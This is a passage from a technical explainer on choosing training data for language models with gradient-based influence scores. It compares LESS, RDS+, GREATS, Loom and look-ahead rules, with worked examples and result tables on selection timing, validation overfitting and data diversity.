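*An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) gives another reason to be more confident about removal. In language models trained on code, the examples with negative influence were more consistent across stages of training than those with positive influence. A helpful example may stop helping once the model has learned from it, whereas a blank page is useless throughout training. The study also found that code in the target programming language was no more helpful on average than code in other languages, but its influence varied much more. Adding more target-language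 code would therefore be inefficient without a way to separate the good examples from the bad.

### Choosing instructions with LESS

Fine-tuning often does require choosing a small part of a large pool. A developer may have hundreds of thousands of example instructions and answers, and want the few thousand that will most improve a model's arithmetic. LESS, the Adam-based version of TracIn mentioned earlier, works as follows:

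1. Fine-tune a LoRA adapter briefly and save several checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's adapter gradient, convert it into an Adam update, and compress it by random projection.
3. Compute and compress the gradients of a few examples from the target task, called queries.
4. Average the cosine similarity between each candidate and each query over the checkpoints.
5. Give each candidate its highest similarity to any query, and keep the candidates with the highest scores.

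LESS became well known for finding that training on a selected 5% of the data could outperform training on all of it, as the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) recounts. Later tests support LESS's gradient scores more clearly than its rule for choosing examples.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested the two parts separately. It compared LESS gradients with two ways of measuring similarity that need less compute because they don't require a backward pass. One, RDS+, uses the language model's internal activations, and the other uses an off-the-shelf sentence encoder.

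The candidates were first divided into ten groups by similarity to the queries, and Llama 2 7B was trained on 500 examples from each group. With LESS, the loss on the queries rose steadily from the most similar group to the least similar. With the measures that need less compute, the patterns were weak or inconsistent, and sometimes the least similar group gave the lowest loss. The steady rise with LESS is strong evidence that the gradients predict which data will lower the query loss.

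A lower loss did not always mean better answers, though. For the most similar group, the sentence encoder led to higher task performance than LESS on four of the five tasks, even though its query loss was much higher.

The researchers then selected between 500 and 10,000 examples. For a fair comparison, they replaced LESS's selection rule with a round-robin, which goes through the queries in turn and picks the most similar remaining candidate for each. LESS did best on three of the five tasks, and RDS+ did best on grade-school maths. Random selection usually did worse with few examples but often caught up as the number grew. With a different pool of instructions, both measures that need less compute matched or beat LESS on task performance. In some cases, even the best selection did not improve on the model before fine-tuning.

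LESS's own selection rule often did poorly, even with its own gradients. It can select only examples that resemble one or two queries, whereas the round-robin gives every query a share. For larger selections, methods that match the selected set to the queries as a whole gave modest gains with the first pool. It therefore makes sense to try a different selection rule with LESS gradients before concluding that the gradients don't work.

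The main drawback is the computation needed for a forward and backward pass over the entire pool. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that developers can reuse the warm-up training and stored candidate gradients for new target tasks, as long as the model and pool stay the same. *LESSER* (2026) reduces the computation by using only output-layer gradients. In a test with corrupted problems, 29.7% of the problems it selected were corrupted, compared with 27.3% for full gradients, and random selection did much worse. Across four models, LESSER often beat random selection, but RDS+ was also competitive on several benchmarks.

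A developer choosing data for one task should compare LESS with both a random sample and a similarity search that takes little compute. If training on the selected data lowers the query loss but doesn't improve the model's answers, a more accurate gradient score is unlikely to help, and the developer needs to change the queries or the loss instead.

### Choosing the next batch

Selecting data during training avoids a separate scoring run. At each step, the program draws more candidate examples than it needs, scores them with the current model, and trains only on the ones it selects. The scores stay up to date as the model learns.

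GREATS, introduced in 2024, looks for the group of candidates that would most reduce the validation loss in one step. It builds the batch greedily, choosing one example at a time and adjusting the remaining scores after each choice. In outline, the score is

adjusted score of z = η g′ · g − η² g · H (sum of the gradients already chosen),

where g is the candidate's gradient, g′ is the gradient of the validation loss and H is that loss's Hessian. The second term lowers the score of a candidate that would repeat what the chosen examples already do. The ghost dot-product supplies the gradient similarities.

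Suppose the validation set has two examples with y = 1, one with x = (1,0) and the other with x = (0,1). The model starts at (0,0) with a total validation loss of 1. The program must choose two of three candidates, which are two copies of A and a new example F with x = (0,1) and y = 0.9. To make the effect easy to see, the learning rate is 0.5 and the update sums the gradients.

Each copy of A has an initial score of 0.5 and F has 0.45, so taking the top two would select both copies. GREATS selects one copy first, which reduces the other's score to 0.25 and leaves F's at 0.45, so it selects F second. Training on A and F lowers the validation loss by 0.72, while training on both copies of A would lower it by only 0.5.

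*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) tested GREATS on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than most experiments of this kind use. The table gives average scores on four tasks with different shares of the training answers corrupted.

| Method | No corruption | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted | Corrupted share of selected examples, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.2 | 51.1 | 47.4 | No selection |
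| Random selection | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.7 | About 20% |
| Highest loss | 52.8 | 47.2 | 41.9 | 44% |
| GREATS | 54.6 | 52.7 | 50.1 | 10% |
| Loom | 56.5 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 4% |

On clean data, GREATS was only slightly better than ordinary training, but its advantage grew as the data got worse. Choosing the examples with the highest loss was harmful because corrupted answers are hard to predict, which is also why wrong labels have high self-influence.

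Loom, the paper's own method, uses no validation set and did even better. It compares each candidate's gradient with those of the rest of the batch, and corrupted answers stand out because their gradients disagree with the others. Like self-influence, it should fail if most examples share the same mistake. These results come from Loom's developers, so an independent test would be useful.

GREATS reached the same average score as ordinary training in 12% fewer steps, but each step took longer, so it saved only 4% of the time. Counting only steps would therefore overstate the saving by a factor of three.

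### How many candidates to draw

Drawing more candidates allows stricter selection, but every candidate must be scored. Fan and colleagues derive that the best number of candidates is twice the batch size, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. They start from the fact that the extra one-step drop in validation loss is proportional to how far the average score of the selected examples exceeds the average for all candidates.

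If the program keeps half of the candidates, the selected ones score 0.80 standard deviations above average. If it keeps a quarter, they score 1.27 standard deviations above average, but the program has to score twice as many candidates to select the same number. The gain per candidate scored is therefore 0.40 standard deviations in the first case and 0.32 in the second, and is highest when the program keeps half.

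By the same reasoning, if all the candidates have nearly the same score, training on the best half offers little over training on a random half. Pretraining runs with models of 124 million and 720 million parameters were consistent with the theory. Before using selection on a full run, developers can score a few hundred candidates and check how much the scores vary.

### Looking several steps ahead

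GREATS measures a candidate's effect immediately after the next step, but later training may erase or amplify that effect. Deng and colleagues propose a K-step look-ahead rule, which estimates how the candidate would change the parameters K steps later, scores it by the dot product of that change with the current validation gradient, and selects the candidates with the highest scores. When K = 0, this is the GREATS score without the greedy adjustment. When K extends to the end of the run, the rule is equivalent to scoring a complete run before retraining.

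A longer look-ahead includes more of the example's effect, but it also accumulates more approximation error. On a small MNIST network trained with AdamW, the best K depended on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Best K of 2, 5, 10 and 25 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 25 |

At the lowest learning rate, the best K was the largest one tried, so a longer look-ahead might have worked better. The trend fits the earlier finding that unrolled scores are more accurate at low learning rates, but the exact values come from one small network, so they shouldn't be used as defaults elsewhere.

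Deng and colleagues also tested the rule on a convolutional network and, with K = 2, on two fine-tuning datasets for Llama 3.2 1B. In all four settings, selecting data during training matched or beat selecting it with scores from a completed run. AdamW-based scores beat SGD-based ones each time, so matching the score to the optimizer improved selection as well as influence estimates. The researchers expect scores from a completed run to remain competitive when training is short or the learning rate is low.

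### When to select

Selecting data during only part of training can work nearly as well as selecting throughout. Wang, Song and colleagues tested this on Pythia-410M after finding that batches near the beginning and end of training had the most influence. They selected examples whose gradients had a high cosine similarity with those of a validation batch. Selecting this way only in the early phase, less than 4% of training, gave about half the improvement of selecting throughout. Selecting during the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave almost the full improvement, and they report that it reduced the computation needed for selection more than fivefold.

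These figures are hard to reconcile. With that schedule, the number of selection steps could fall fivefold only if the run lasted no more than 22,500 steps, and the first 2,000 steps would then be at least about 9% of the run. The general result is still useful, because trying selection for a short period at the start takes little compute. The best length for that period may depend on the learning-rate schedule.

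In reinforcement learning, developers can select data less often and still benefit. *LESSER* chose new maths problems after every 10 updates to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the final accuracy of random selection after 15 updates, 70% fewer than random selection took. As with GREATS, the time saved would be smaller because scoring also takes time.

### Overfitting to the validation set

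All of these methods except self-influence and Loom favour data that lowers the loss on a chosen validation set. If that set is small or unusual, the selected data may improve performance on it without making the model better in general.

*Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) found that data selected by LESS for a particular benchmark gave high scores on that benchmark, but data selected by the paper's own method, NAIT, transferred better to tasks that had not guided the selection. Weaker transfer is not a problem if the developer cares about only one task, but it matters for a general assistant, because selecting data for arithmetic could remove the examples that keep it good at other things.

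The wording of the validation examples can also affect which training data is selected, so two developers who want the same ability could select different data. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* rewrote validation examples without changing their meaning and found that their gradients varied widely. The paper reduces the problem by using gradients from a layer that is less sensitive to wording. A simpler precaution is to include several phrasings of each example and average their gradients.

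Developers should also use three separate sets of examples: one for scoring the data, one for choosing settings such as K or the share to remove, and one for the final test. Otherwise a method can appear to work only because the developer tuned it to the test examples.

### Keeping the selected data varied

A set of high-scoring examples can be worse than its individual scores suggest, because an example's score doesn't depend on what else has been selected. TracInCP gives a hundred copies of a helpful text the same high score, so all of them may be selected. The simplest solution is to remove near-copies before scoring. One of the selection rules that Nayak and colleagues tested gives less weight to candidates with many close neighbours.

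Selecting data during training partly limits repetition, because once the model has learned from one copy of an example, the gradients of the other copies shrink and their scores fall. Scores from a completed run don't change in this way, so selecting data with them requires an explicit limit on repetition.

Removing copies does not guarantee variety, since a thousand different arithmetic questions still teach only arithmetic. Fan and colleagues keep some lower-scoring candidates by selecting at random, with a probability that rises with the score:

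probability of selecting z ∝ exp(score of z / τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the scores affect selection. A candidate that scores τ higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight. Selection is almost uniformly random at a very high temperature, while at a very low one it nearly always picks the top-scoring candidates. Developers can also reserve part of each batch for random examples, or set a minimum share for each topic or source.

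Developers can check whether selection has become too narrow by tracking the loss on a random sample of the original data held out of training. If this loss rises while the validation loss keeps falling, the selected data are probably too specialised, and developers should raise the temperature or remove fewer examples.
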